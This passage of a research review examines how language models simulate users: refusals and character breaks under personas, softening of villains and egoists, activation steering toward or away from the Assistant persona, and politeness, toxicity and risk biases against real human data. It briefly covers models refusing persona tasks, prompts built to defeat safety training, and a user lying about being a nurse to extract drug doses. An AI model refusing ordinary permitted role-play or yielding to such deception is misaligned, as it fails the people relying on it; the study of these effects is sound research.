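Lutz and colleagues found a similar split between model families when they had five models describe themselves as members of 15 groups defined by race and gender. They counted role violations, which include refusals and answers given as an AI. Llama 3.3 70B and two OLMo 2 models broke character in at most 2.4% of cases. Gemma 3 27B, the next generation after Gemma 2, broke character every time for some combinations of persona and prompt, especially with nonbinary personas and prompts written as an interview. The researchers suspect a conflict between the persona and a standing instruction to behave as an assistant. The interview format also made the models' self-descriptions less stereotyped,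 so a developer who adopts it for this benefit should check for more breaks in character.

Both studies date from 2025 and use personas defined only by demographic labels, with no offensive tastes. A model that will speak as a nonbinary person or a white man may still refuse to speak as someone who wants an ethnic group mocked. The 2026 result with Linnea suggests that leading models still differ in when they decline, but she is a librarian, and declining was arguably part of her character.

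No published study appears to have measured how often simulated users refuse to choose between two answers. The available refusal rates come from tasks involving opinions, word lists, labels and self-descriptions. A researcher could test this directly by showing a model the same pairs of answers under ordinary and disfavored personas, and counting refusals when it speaks as the user, chooses as the user and predicts the user's choice. The test should include a version in which the model can answer freely, because the results for Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 show that a strict format can remove many refusals. A model that has to return A or B will nearly always return one of them, so a low refusal rate would not show that it had picked the answer the user would prefer.

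## Models that play a user but soften the user's character

Softening is harder to detect than refusal because the output looks like valid data. Suppose a developer has a model judge 10,000 pairs of jokes as Frank. If the model refuses 500 times, a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" will find most of the refusals, and the developer can discard those pairs or try another model. If the model answers every time but picks the clean joke in 3,000 cases where Frank would have picked the dirty one, all 10,000 answers look usable and the developer sees no sign of a problem. Repeating the run won't remove this systematic bias, and the agreement between runs makes the data look reliable. To find the error, the developer would need to know Frank's real preferences, which they built the simulation to learn.

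A written conversation can be just as misleading. In their review of language models in social simulation, *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) argue that people who check simulations often can't tell sound decisions from unsound ones when the model explains both fluently. To measure this, they propose having people rate how plausible each decision looks and calculating how often a sound decision gets a higher rating than an unsound one. A result of 50% would mean that the raters did no better than chance. They also advise evaluators to ignore the explanations and look only at what the simulated people did. For preference data, that could mean comparing Frank's list of choices with his sister's. If the lists are nearly the same, the model is probably playing at least one of them badly.

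The review also proposes a score that keeps refusal apart from poor acting:

persona adherence = (1 − refusal rate) × (1 − rate of breaking character) × (match with the persona in the remaining answers)

If a model refuses to be Frank 2% of the time, breaks character in 3% of the rest and matches his persona in 60% of what remains, it scores 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.60, or about 0.57. Eliminating every refusal and break in character would raise the score only to 0.60. Taillandier and colleagues suggest the formula for future experiments, so these numbers are invented.

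### Playing heroes and villains

Softening is easier to study with characters from novels, because a judge can compare the performance with a personality that the author has already established. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built from such characters, called Moral RolePlay. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, labeled each character's traits and assigned the character to one of four moral levels. From most to least moral, the levels are paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*; flawed but good characters; egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm; and villains, such as the cruel boy king Joffrey Baratheon, who set out to hurt people or cause chaos. The test has 800 characters from 325 scenes, with 200 at each level.

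Yi and colleagues told the model in the prompt that it was an expert actor and had to keep the character's persona and tone throughout. They then gave it a character profile and a scene description, and the model continued the story. They chose the actor framing to make clear that the task was a performance, so that they could tell weak acting from refusal.

Language models then judged the results, listing each inconsistency with the character and giving it a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

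S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × D_m + 0.15 × T

where D is the sum of the severities, D_m is the single highest severity, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates characters with longer parts, who have more chances to slip. A character who speaks six times and makes one mistake of severity 4 scores 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.5. A second mistake, of severity 2, lowers the score to 2.5.

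Averaged over 18 models, the scores fell as the characters got worse. Here are the averages with the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.41 | 3.34 | 2.95 | 2.96 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.10 | 3.05 | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.42 | 3.27 | 2.97 | 2.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.20 | 3.37 | 2.89 | 2.56 |
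| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.23 | 3.08 | 2.63 | 2.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.26 | 3.09 | 2.63 | 2.41 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.33 |

The total drop of 0.59 is slightly more than the deduction for one extra mistake of the mildest kind. Nearly three-quarters of it occurs between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, and only 0.09 between the egoists and the villains. The models therefore had most of their trouble with selfishness, and outright malice added little. Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max and OpenAI's o3 even played villains better than egoists.

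A model's general quality was a poor guide to how well it played villains. Yi and colleagues compared their ranking of models as villains with Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbot answers. GLM-4.6 ranked first at playing villains but tenth on Arena, while the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 ranked fourteenth at playing villains but tied for first on Arena. A developer who picks the most popular chatbot as a simulator may therefore get one that plays such characters worse than a lower-ranked model would.

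Letting the models reason first did not help. In the seven models that could run with or without written reasoning, adding it changed the average for villains from 2.59 to 2.57 and for egoists from 2.74 to 2.69. These differences are tiny, but they give no reason to expect that a simulator will play Frank more faithfully if it thinks about him before choosing. Telling the model that it was the character, rather than that it was playing the character, also made almost no difference for villains (2.61 and 2.60).

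### Which traits models get wrong

In an earlier version of the paper, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) break down the penalties by trait, with higher numbers meaning worse acting. Negative traits averaged 3.41, neutral ones 3.23 and positive ones 3.16. Among villains, the negative traits with the highest penalties were hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52). Cruelty had a lower penalty, at 3.33. The researchers conclude that models struggle to portray traits that contradict their training to be helpful and honest.

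Loyalty doesn't fit this explanation, because no safety rule discourages it. Loyal paragons had an average penalty of 3.43, higher than that of cruel villains, and loyal villains had 3.74, higher than the average for any of the wicked traits. Loyalty may be difficult to play for another reason, such as the need to keep track of who a character owes something to. Each character also has several traits, so a penalty recorded under one trait may be caused by another.

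The villains that models played best were often blunt. Francis Begbie, the brawler in *Trainspotting*, had an average penalty of 1.29, although he is listed as violent, impulsive and irritable. A minor bully from *Les Misérables* had a penalty of 0.28. The worst-played villain, a paranoid and withdrawn killer from *The Alienist*, had a penalty of 3.88. Individual characters appear in few scenes, and models may know some of them from their training text, so these extremes are only suggestive.

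When models failed to play a schemer, they often made the character openly hostile instead. In one scene from a fantasy novel, Maeve, a queen skilled in manipulation, tries to seduce the suspicious king Erawan to get into his tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the scene into a shouting match in which she insulted him and he threatened to send her home in pieces. The judge took off 16 points, partly because Maeve gave away valuable information for nothing. GLM-4.6 wrote a wary exchange of hints and lost 8 points. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training penalizes deceptive language more than plain aggression.

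Claude's Maeve was louder and ruder than the original but much less cunning. Moral RolePlay gives low scores for mismatches with the character in any direction, so its scores don't measure how many of the mismatches were softening.

### Whether safety training is the cause

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, but they tested 18 post-trained models and none of their base versions, so they could not compare the same model before and after safety training. They also did not measure how much safety training each model had received, and they describe the Claude models as highly safety-aligned based on their reputation. The four Claude entries did drop more than average between paragons and villains, by 0.64 to 0.81, but DeepSeek-V3 dropped the most, by 0.85. Qwen3-Max scored lowest for both villains and paragons, so it looks like a weak actor in general. The models also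 differ in size, training text and much else besides their safety training.

A character type's rarity in fiction can't explain the main result. Villains make up only 2.6% of the 54,591 character portrayals in the full collection from which Yi and colleagues drew their test, so models may have read fewer stories about them. But the large drop comes at the egoists, who make up 27.5% of the portrayals, more than the paragons' 23.6%.

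A more serious rival explanation is that deceitful characters are harder to play. A model playing a deceiver has to keep track of both what the character says and what he wants over a whole scene, while a brave character can simply act bravely. This would explain, without safety training, why models had the most trouble with deceit and hypocrisy among villains' negative traits, less with cruelty, and so little with the blunt Begbie. If models were avoiding whatever is most offensive, cruelty should have been among the hardest traits. The pattern fits better with training in honesty and helpfulness, or with deceit being hard to write, and Moral RolePlay can't distinguish between those two explanations.

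The judges are another source of doubt because they are also language models and may share the blind spots of the models they grade. For instance, a judge could mark a manipulator's friendly words as out of character even though he manipulates people by being friendly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which assigned the moral levels, was also one of the models tested. If it labeled some characters based on its own interpretation of them, it may have had an advantage in playing them.

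The decline across moral levels appeared in most of the 18 models and under both wordings of the prompt, so it is unlikely to come from one particular setup. Safety training is plausibly part of the cause. The main evidence is that Lyman and colleagues, who did compare base and post-trained versions, found a similar tendency to avoid expressing dislike.

### From villains to users

The result for egoists is the most relevant to simulated users, since selfishness is common among ordinary people. If an ordinary user wants help avoiding his share of a restaurant bill, a simulator might have him offer to pay for everyone. Another user might lie to a chatbot about being a nurse so that it will discuss drug doses. A model that can't sustain the lie may have him confess by the third message, and the chatbot's developer would then never see how it handles a convincing liar.

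Frank is crude rather than selfish or deceitful, and the models' success with Begbie gives some hope that they can play crude men. But the prompts for Begbie named a fictional character and told the model that it was acting, while a developer may only describe Frank and ask for his message. Moral RolePlay also tests only how well models voice a character, so it can't show whether the same models would pick the right joke for Frank.

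### An assistant playing someone else

One proposed explanation for softening is that a post-trained model remains an assistant while it plays another person. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in its first stage of training, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, a developer who prompts the model to play a user named Frank may get something like the Assistant's imitation of Frank, with Frank's age and hobbies but the Assistant's patience and good manners. This could happen with any persona, including one that violates no safety rule.

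In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal representation of the Assistant persona in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They used activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and again as itself. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the model's normal answers. The difference is a direction in activation space that points from other characters toward the Assistant.

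This direction closely matched the main way the roles differed. Evaluators and consultants were near the Assistant's end, and bards and ghosts were near the opposite end. In Llama, the traits least like the default Assistant were edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic and flippant. Several of these traits describe Frank, so on this measure he is about as far from the Assistant as a human persona can be.

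Models often kept their identity as an AI while playing a role. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. They then steered the model away from the Assistant by adding a fixed vector to its activations as it wrote, and it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. They chose 50 roles near the Assistant's end for this test because models tended to stay an AI in them, so the result doesn't show how often a model would keep its AI identity in a role like Frank's.

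Steering models toward the Assistant directly softened the characters they played. Lu and colleagues gave the models 1,100 prompts that each paired a harmful character with a harmful question. After steering, the models gave far fewer harmful answers, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Most of the time, the models still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. Llama, playing an eco-extremist asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, suggested vandalism and cyberattacks before steering. Afterward, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. A developer who checked those answers only for refusals would miss that the extremist had become an ordinary campaigner.

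The experiment shows that pushing a model toward the Assistant can soften a character. It doesn't show that the same thing causes the softening developers see in normal use, where nobody changes the activations. Without steering, the same prompts drew harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Unlike ordinary personas, these prompts were designed to defeat safety training, but the rates are still too high to support a claim that safety-trained models can't voice such people. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant.

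Part of the Assistant seems to exist before post-training. When the researchers added the same direction to the activations of two base models, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and as friendly or kind. Post-training appears to build on those human characters and add the knowledge of being an AI.

### Steering a model toward the user

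Jeong, Lee and colleagues applied the idea to simulated users in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026). They define "assistant bias" as a simulator's tendency to cooperate and work toward the goal when real users would get frustrated or give up. Their main model was Qwen 3.5 9B, a small post-trained model.

They took 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, 30 from each of 24 types, and had the model reflect on every conversation twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. Another model, GPT-5 Mini, threw out reflections that did not fit the assigned role. The researchers recorded the activation at the first token of each remaining reflection and averaged the differences:

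v = average over conversations d of [h(d, user) − h(d, assistant)]

Both reflections concern the same conversation, so its topic largely cancels out and the role remains. To steer the model, the researchers add v to its activations at one layer. At a strength of 0.3, the highest they used in the main tests, the added vector is 30% as long as the activation.

Steering made the model's messages much more like a user's. Without steering, it asked for help with flat-pack furniture by telling the assistant to review the manual, organize the tools and explain each step. With steering, it wrote a greeting and two short sentences. Thirty human raters scored such requests for brevity, informality and how little they revealed at once, and steering raised the average from 2.23 to 3.77 out of 5. Steering the other way made the messages longer and more formal. The steering direction also pointed away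 from most of the 20 assistant-like traits the researchers measured, especially being accommodating, rational and cooperative, though the relationships were modest.

Steering made the model predict more early exits, whether or not the chatbot had let the user down, but did not improve its timing. Jeong and colleagues showed the model 735 real conversations turn by turn and had it predict when the user would quit. It predicted an early exit in 48% of the conversations without steering and 67% at full strength, but named the exact turn in 4.4% of cases both times. In conversations where the user had got what they wanted, its predictions of early exits rose from 27% to 56%.

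The researchers next had the model play students in math tutoring and compared it with real students. Steering the model toward users in general raised overall similarity from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5. All of that gain came from writing style, and the simulated students worked through problems no more realistically than before. An unsteered model did much better, reaching 3.50, when it had a profile of the particular student, the usual length of their messages and an instruction to reason first.

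| Share of student messages with | Real students | Unsteered model | Steered at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

The unsteered model rarely misunderstood anything, as one would expect of an assistant pretending to be a student. Steering nearly corrected this, but the steered model expressed far too much doubt, made too many mistakes, and asked about twice as many questions as real students did.

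Steering also made the students more alike. A judge ranked four versions of a conversation by how clearly they showed a feature of the student's writing style. The unsteered version ranked first most often (35%), and the most strongly steered version ranked last most often (38%). This is a serious problem for a developer collecting personalized preferences, who needs data that shows how users differ.

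Without any steering, conversations in which the model's activations lay further in the user's direction were more similar to the real conversations (a correlation of 0.43, or 0.31 after controlling for message length). In a separate set of simulations, the activations moved away from the user's direction as the conversation went on. A simulator that starts as a believable Frank may therefore become more like an assistant by the tenth message, and checking only the opening messages would miss this change.

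Checks on two other small models gave broadly similar results for message style, although strong steering sometimes made them write nonsense. None of the simulated users had offensive or disfavored tastes, which limits how far the study applies to Frank. It also makes the study useful, because safety rules can hardly explain why a model plays a confused math student too competently.

### A narrower range of outputs

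A simpler explanation is that post-training narrows the range of what a model produces in any role. Taillandier and colleagues cite work by La Cava and Tagarelli, who found that instruction training and preference training make several open models' behavior less varied and their responses more conventional. The review distinguishes this from an averaging effect that begins in the first stage of training, when a model has little text by some groups to learn from and fills the gaps with what is typical of others. On either account, the model plays Frank too mildly because he is unusual, and the explanation doesn't require a hidden Assistant.

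The two accounts make different predictions about people at the other extreme. Suppose real users range from 0 to 10 in crudeness, with an average of 5, and that Frank is a 9 and his prim sister is a 1. If post-training only moves every simulated user toward the average, the model might play Frank as a 7 and his sister as a 3. If the Assistant's manners carry over into every role, the model might again play Frank as a 7, but it would play his sister as a 1 or as even more polite. A developer can therefore tell the accounts apart by checking the sister as well as Frank. The exception is when the range has narrowed around a polite default instead of the human average. The sister would then hardly change, and the two accounts would be difficult to distinguish.

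Moral RolePlay doesn't show whether the softening comes from the Assistant or from a reduced range of human behavior, because its scores count mistakes without recording their direction, and paragons may do well because they resemble the default. The economist character that said Alibaba had made it is better evidence for the Assistant, since a reduced range of human behavior would not by itself make a character claim to be software. The finding that one direction in the activations changes so much of a user's manner is also better evidence for the Assistant. But steering away from the Assistant produced a generic student, more hesitant and error-prone than the real ones, instead of restoring the differences between students. A model steered the same way might make Frank and his sister both curt and impatient without giving him a dirtier sense of humor than hers.

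## Simulating rude, crude and risk-taking users

Researchers have to observe ordinary people to learn how rude they are. In 2025 and 2026, several groups compared simulated users with real people in the same situation. Most found the simulated users too polite, but in one experiment some models wrote more toxic messages than the people they were simulating.

### Customers who are too polite

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 customer-service tasks. The tasks come from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent changes flight bookings and handles shop returns under a company's rules. A language model normally plays the customer, but Zhou and colleagues gave the customer's instructions to people and kept the same agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Three people did each task.

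GPT-4o used a polite word such as "please", "thanks" or "sorry" in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, one person typed only those, while GPT-4o answered "Sure!" and put the same details into full sentences. When the agent got a booking wrong, a person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologized and suggested another way to proceed. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

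For each measure of behavior, the researchers scored how close a simulator's rate M came to the human rate H:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o scores about 48 on politeness, calculated as 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3). A simulator with a third of the human rate would score about the same as one with three times the human rate, so only the rates themselves show that the error is toward softening. An overall index combines four kinds of behavior with comparisons of how often the agent succeeded and how users rated it. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other reached 92.7. Outside OpenAI's models, more capable models were not reliably better simulators. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

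Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5 Mini less polite on 50 tasks by prompting it to vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Share of customer's messages with | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite word | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Emotion or frustration | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| A change of approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |

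The new prompt removed about half of the excess politeness but doubled the uncertainty, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Emotional words became rarer, although the prompt had asked for frustration. The usual prompt had already matched people on those words, because people seldom used them either. So in this test, the simulated customers' main fault was constant politeness rather than a lack of outbursts. The test covered only one prompt on one small model, so it can't show that prompting never works.

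The people in this experiment were also acting, so they had less reason to be angry than customers who had paid for the faulty air purifier. Real customers may therefore be ruder than these participants, and the true gap may be wider.

### A prompt that limits politeness

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran τ-bench's shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated customer, played by GPT-4o, was polite in 39.2% of its messages, compared with 19.9% for the people. Rates for the different groups of people ranged only from 15.6% to 24.0%, so differences between countries, dialects or ages can't explain the gap.

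The researchers then tested whether making the customer less polite would change the agent's results. They had run tasks five times each with a simulated customer and chosen 18, three at each of six difficulty levels based on the number of successes, from none to five. For the new test, they told the simulated customer to be polite at most once or twice in a conversation. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, and the agent's overall success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%.

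Chance could account for much of this movement. With five runs of 18 tasks, a fall from 50.0% to 46.7% is three fewer successes out of 90. A task that succeeds half the time would change levels about three times in four if rerun five times with the same prompt. Seshadri and colleagues report no such repeat for the 18 tasks. Their result shows that five runs give an unstable estimate of difficulty, but it is weak evidence that politeness caused the change.

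With the new prompt, the average gap over the six levels between the agent's success with simulated customers and its success with people fell by 4.9 points for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English, 6.2 for Indians and 4.2 for Kenyans. It rose by 2.4 points for white Americans who speak Standard American English and by 1.0 for Nigerians. If these changes are real, a developer can't correct for politeness with one instruction for everyone.

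### Complaints on a video app

In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of people acting a part. Their benchmark, OmniBehavior, consists of three months of records from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese app for videos and shopping. In each of 6,000 tasks, a model received a user's profile, history and current situation, such as a video or a product on sale. It then predicted what the user did, including whether they liked or bought something, how long they watched, and what they wrote to customer service.

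Real users often wrote angrily to customer service, while the simulated users' messages were mostly neutral or positive. The real messages often included "refund", "fake", "broken" and "hurry up". The simulated users preferred phrases such as "could you" and "may I ask", and did more to avoid blaming anyone. Chen and colleagues call this a "Utopian Tendency".

The simulated users were also too enthusiastic. Real users took a given action, such as liking a video or buying a product, less than 10% of the time, and the models overestimated such engagement by 40 to 60%. This bias matters more for preference data than politeness does, because it affects what simulated users accept or reject. A simulated user who likes nearly everything gives little information about what the real user dislikes.

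The models also made users too similar to one another. Chen and colleagues calculated the rates of 19 actions for each user, then compared how much those rates varied within one user's history with how much they differed between users. For real people, the variation within a user's history was about 0.29 times the difference between users. For simulated users, it was 0.7 to 0.87 times the difference.

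Chen and colleagues partly blame alignment training for the politeness, but they tested no base models, so they can't separate its effect from other causes. Before building the benchmark, they also removed interactions that a language model had flagged as harmful, including hate speech and violence. The real users in the benchmark are therefore milder than they were on the app, and the benchmark can't show how a model would simulate the most abusive ones.

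### When the model is nastier than the person

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) found the opposite error in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* when they gave models a person's own writing. They chose 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 American election, and had six models answer the same posts those people had answered. The models were a larger and a smaller one from each of Google, Mistral AI and DeepSeek. In one version of the test, the model received only a number for the person's politics, from −1 for strongly Democratic to +1 for strongly Republican. In the other, it received the person's username, self-description and 30 of their posts, but no number.

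An automatic classifier scored each reply for toxicity from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.6 counted as toxic. About 5% of the people's own replies were toxic by this measure. All six models wrote few toxic replies when given only the political score. Toxic replies were more common when the models were given the 30 posts, and both Google models then exceeded the human rate.

The researchers also compared each reply with the 30 posts that the model had just read. If the reply has toxicity t, its percentile is

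P(t) = (number of the 30 posts with toxicity of t or less) / 30

If a model copied a person's habits, its replies would range from as mild as the person's mildest post to as nasty as their nastiest, with an average toxicity percentile of about 50% among that person's posts. Most models' replies were centered above 50%. The smaller Google model's replies clustered at 100%, so many were at least as toxic as the worst post it had been shown.

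A model can exceed a person's usual toxicity without writing many replies that count as toxic. Suppose most of a woman's posts score 0.1 and the model, writing as her, produces a reply that scores 0.3. The reply is ruder than usual for her but far below 0.6. Nudo and colleagues do not report percentiles for people's own replies, so the model's percentiles may overstate its exaggeration if people are ruder in these replies than in the posts the model read. The comparison with the 5% rate avoids this problem because it compares the model's replies with people's own replies.

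The models exaggerated harmless features too. DeepSeek's model used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did. It also portrayed moderate users as partisan. When it played users whose posts had mostly supported neither party, 71% of its replies were neutral if it was given only the political score, but only 13% were neutral if it was given the 30 posts.

Nudo and colleagues suggest that the posts weaken the effect of safety training, and that models pick up whatever is most striking in them. They tested neither explanation, and a base model might exaggerate in the same way. The experiment still shows that safety training doesn't always prevent toxic role-play. A developer who saw only the version with the political score would conclude that these models were too mild.

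### Gambles and investments

A safety-trained model might also play reckless people too cautiously. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tested whether alignment training changes a model's own attitude to risk. They took Mistral 7B, a small open model that had received little such training, and trained one version to be harmless, one to be helpful, one to be honest, and one to be all three. The original model mostly described itself as risk-neutral when asked. The version trained on all three qualities described itself as risk-averse in 98% of its answers.

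The model's investments also became more cautious. The researchers gave each version $10 and let it put any part of the money into an asset with an even chance of doubling or losing it. The version with all three kinds of training invested the least. When dividing money between government bonds and a stock fund, it also put more into bonds. Telling it to love risk did not easily reverse the change.

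Ouyang and colleagues tested the same model before and after training, so they have better evidence of training's effect than a study that only compares finished models with people. But they did the training themselves on a small model, and a company's safety training may have a different effect. The $10 gamble is also a crude measure of risk tolerance. It breaks even on average, so even a slightly cautious investor should put in nothing, and a small change in risk tolerance could produce a large change in the amount invested. The model also wasn't playing a character, so these results alone can't show that it would simulate a gambler badly.

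*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) comes closer to that question. In this study GPT-4o and o1-mini, another OpenAI model, simulated real survey respondents choosing between lotteries, with four sets of respondents from different places. The researchers fitted a standard formula to the choices, in which the value a person places on an amount of money x is

u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

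and r measures aversion to risk. Take an even chance of winning $100 or nothing. Someone with an r of 0 would value it at $50, its average payout. With an r of 0.5 the value falls to $25, and with 0.7 to about $10. Both models generally came out more risk-averse than the people they were simulating, though o1-mini was closer. The estimates also changed when the researchers switched between English and Chinese, so the models weren't reproducing a fixed attitude for each respondent. With no base models in the comparison, the excess caution can't be put down to safety training specifically.

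In a newer experiment, reported in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), people and copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B played a game of foraging for food near a predator. Without a persona, the model's estimated risk preference averaged 0.65, which is well within the human range, compared with 0.74 for people. But its spread was only 0.19, compared with 0.33 for people. A model like this could represent the average player fairly well and still produce too few bold and timid players.

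Personas were then used to restore the missing variety, but a persona can create too much of it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had people and models play a game about a race to develop AI, in which players make safe or unsafe moves. Changing a model's persona from the lowest of six levels of risk-taking to the highest raised its share of unsafe moves by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The 341 people had taken a paid test of their attitude to risk before playing, and their scores were almost unrelated to their unsafe moves (a correlation of −0.015). A test that measures a person is different from a persona that instructs a model, but a developer who turned each person's score into a persona would have produced large differences in play that the people didn't show.

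Ouyang and colleagues' small model stayed cautious when told to love risk, but the newer models in the race game changed their play a lot when given a bolder persona. The tasks differ, so the results don't directly conflict, but a developer shouldn't assume that a current model will play every risk-taker too cautiously.

### How the description affects the error

Whether a simulated user comes out too mild or exaggerated seems to depend on what the developer gives the model. If the model has little information about how a person speaks, it tends to give them the mild manners of an assistant. If it has samples of their writing, it can repeat their most noticeable habits too often. If it has an explicit label such as "risk-loving", it may treat the label as an order and apply it everywhere.

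The kind of information about a user may matter more than the amount. The models in OmniBehavior were too polite even with a long history for each user, but those histories were mostly actions such as watching and liking, which contain no sentences to imitate. Nudo and colleagues instead supplied 30 posts in the person's own words. Labels also vary in their effect. A numerical score for a person's politics had little influence on most models' replies, perhaps because the models had to work out how someone with that score would write. In the race game, a bold persona corresponds directly to one of the available moves. None of these studies compared action histories, posts and labels using the same people and the same model, so the evidence for this pattern comes from comparing different experiments.

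Suppose Frank swears in one message out of ten. He nearly always prefers dirty jokes, but he wants a clean one for his granddaughter's card. A model simulating Frank from only his age and hobbies might never swear. Given 30 of his messages, it might swear in half of its own. Told that he "loves vulgar jokes", it might pick a dirty one for the card. A developer who adds detail because the first version is too mild may therefore make the simulation too crude.

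Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. If half of a group of simulated users never swear and the other half swear in two messages out of ten, the group averages one in ten, the same as real users like Frank. A check of the overall rate would miss that every simulated user swears either too much or too little. Researchers can catch this by comparing each simulated user with the person it represents, as Nudo and colleagues did using percentiles.

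### Manner and choices

Most of the evidence about rude users concerns manner, while the evidence about risk concerns choices.

| Study | Manner | Choices, actions or ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Politeness, length, uncertainty | Ratings of the agent |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Politeness, questions | None |
| Chen, Xu and colleagues | Tone of complaints | Liking, buying, watching |
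| Nudo and colleagues | Toxicity, emojis, partisanship | None |
| Ouyang and colleagues | None | Gambles and investments |
| *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* | None | Lotteries |
| *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* | None | Where to look for food |
| *Humans Are More Diverse* | None | Safe or unsafe moves |

None of the eight studies collected preference pairs. A model that makes Frank say "please" may still predict which joke he would pick. A model that is too cautious with lotteries might still choose the reckless travel advice a climber would want to read.

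The ratings that Zhou and colleagues collected are the closest thing to a judgment of answers. After each conversation, people rated the agent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 gave higher ratings than people did, by 55% of the scale's range for how human the agent seemed and by 18% for its overall performance, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

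Raising every rating by the same amount would not distort a preference dataset, since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. But GPT-5.1 rated a robotic manner far more leniently than an unfinished task, so it might choose a stiff answer that did the job over a friendlier one that fell slightly short more often than real users would.

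## Differences between simulated left-wing and right-wing users

If safety training makes models avoid harsh opinions, it could affect simulated users on one side of politics more than the other. The usual claim is that it makes right-wing users too moderate more often than left-wing ones. Suppose a developer simulates two voters. Ray wants immigration cut sharply, Nina wants police budgets cut sharply, and both hold these ordinary partisan views firmly. If the claim is right, a safety-trained model will portray Ray as more moderate than he is, and will do this less to Nina.

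Showing that a model plays Ray too mildly isn't enough to confirm the claim. Say that Ray and Nina are each an 8 on a scale of firmness from 0 to 10, and that a post-trained model plays Ray as a 4 and Nina as a 6. If the base version of the same model plays both of them as a 7, post-training has added 3 points of softening to Ray and 1 to Nina, as the claim predicts. If the base version also plays Ray as a 4 and Nina as a 6, post-training has added nothing, and the difference between them has some other cause. The claim is therefore about a difference between two differences:

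(softening that post-training adds to right-wing users) − (softening that it adds to left-wing users) > 0

A full test needs left-wing and right-wing personas, base and post-trained versions of one model, and real voters to compare them with. Most available studies have only some of these.

A political lean can also enter the data when a model writes too few conservative personas, plays them badly, or scores answers in a way that favors one side. In a finished dataset, all three could look like the same shortage of conservative choices, but each needs a different remedy.

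### Writing the personas

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, measured what happens when a model writes the personas itself. They started with 1,000 people for each American state, described only by census facts such as age, sex and race. They then had a language model add to these descriptions in three increasing amounts:

- facts chosen from fixed categories, such as income and occupation
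- those facts plus subjective details, such as party and hobbies
- a free description of the person in the model's own words

Six open models wrote about a million personas in total. The researchers then had models vote on behalf of the personas in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections.

The bare census personas came closest to the real results. As the model wrote more of each persona, the vote moved further left. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes, the Democrats won every state in the 2024 simulation with the fullest descriptions, although the Republican candidate won the actual election. The simulations of 2016 and 2020 also shifted left, even though the models' training data presumably included those results.

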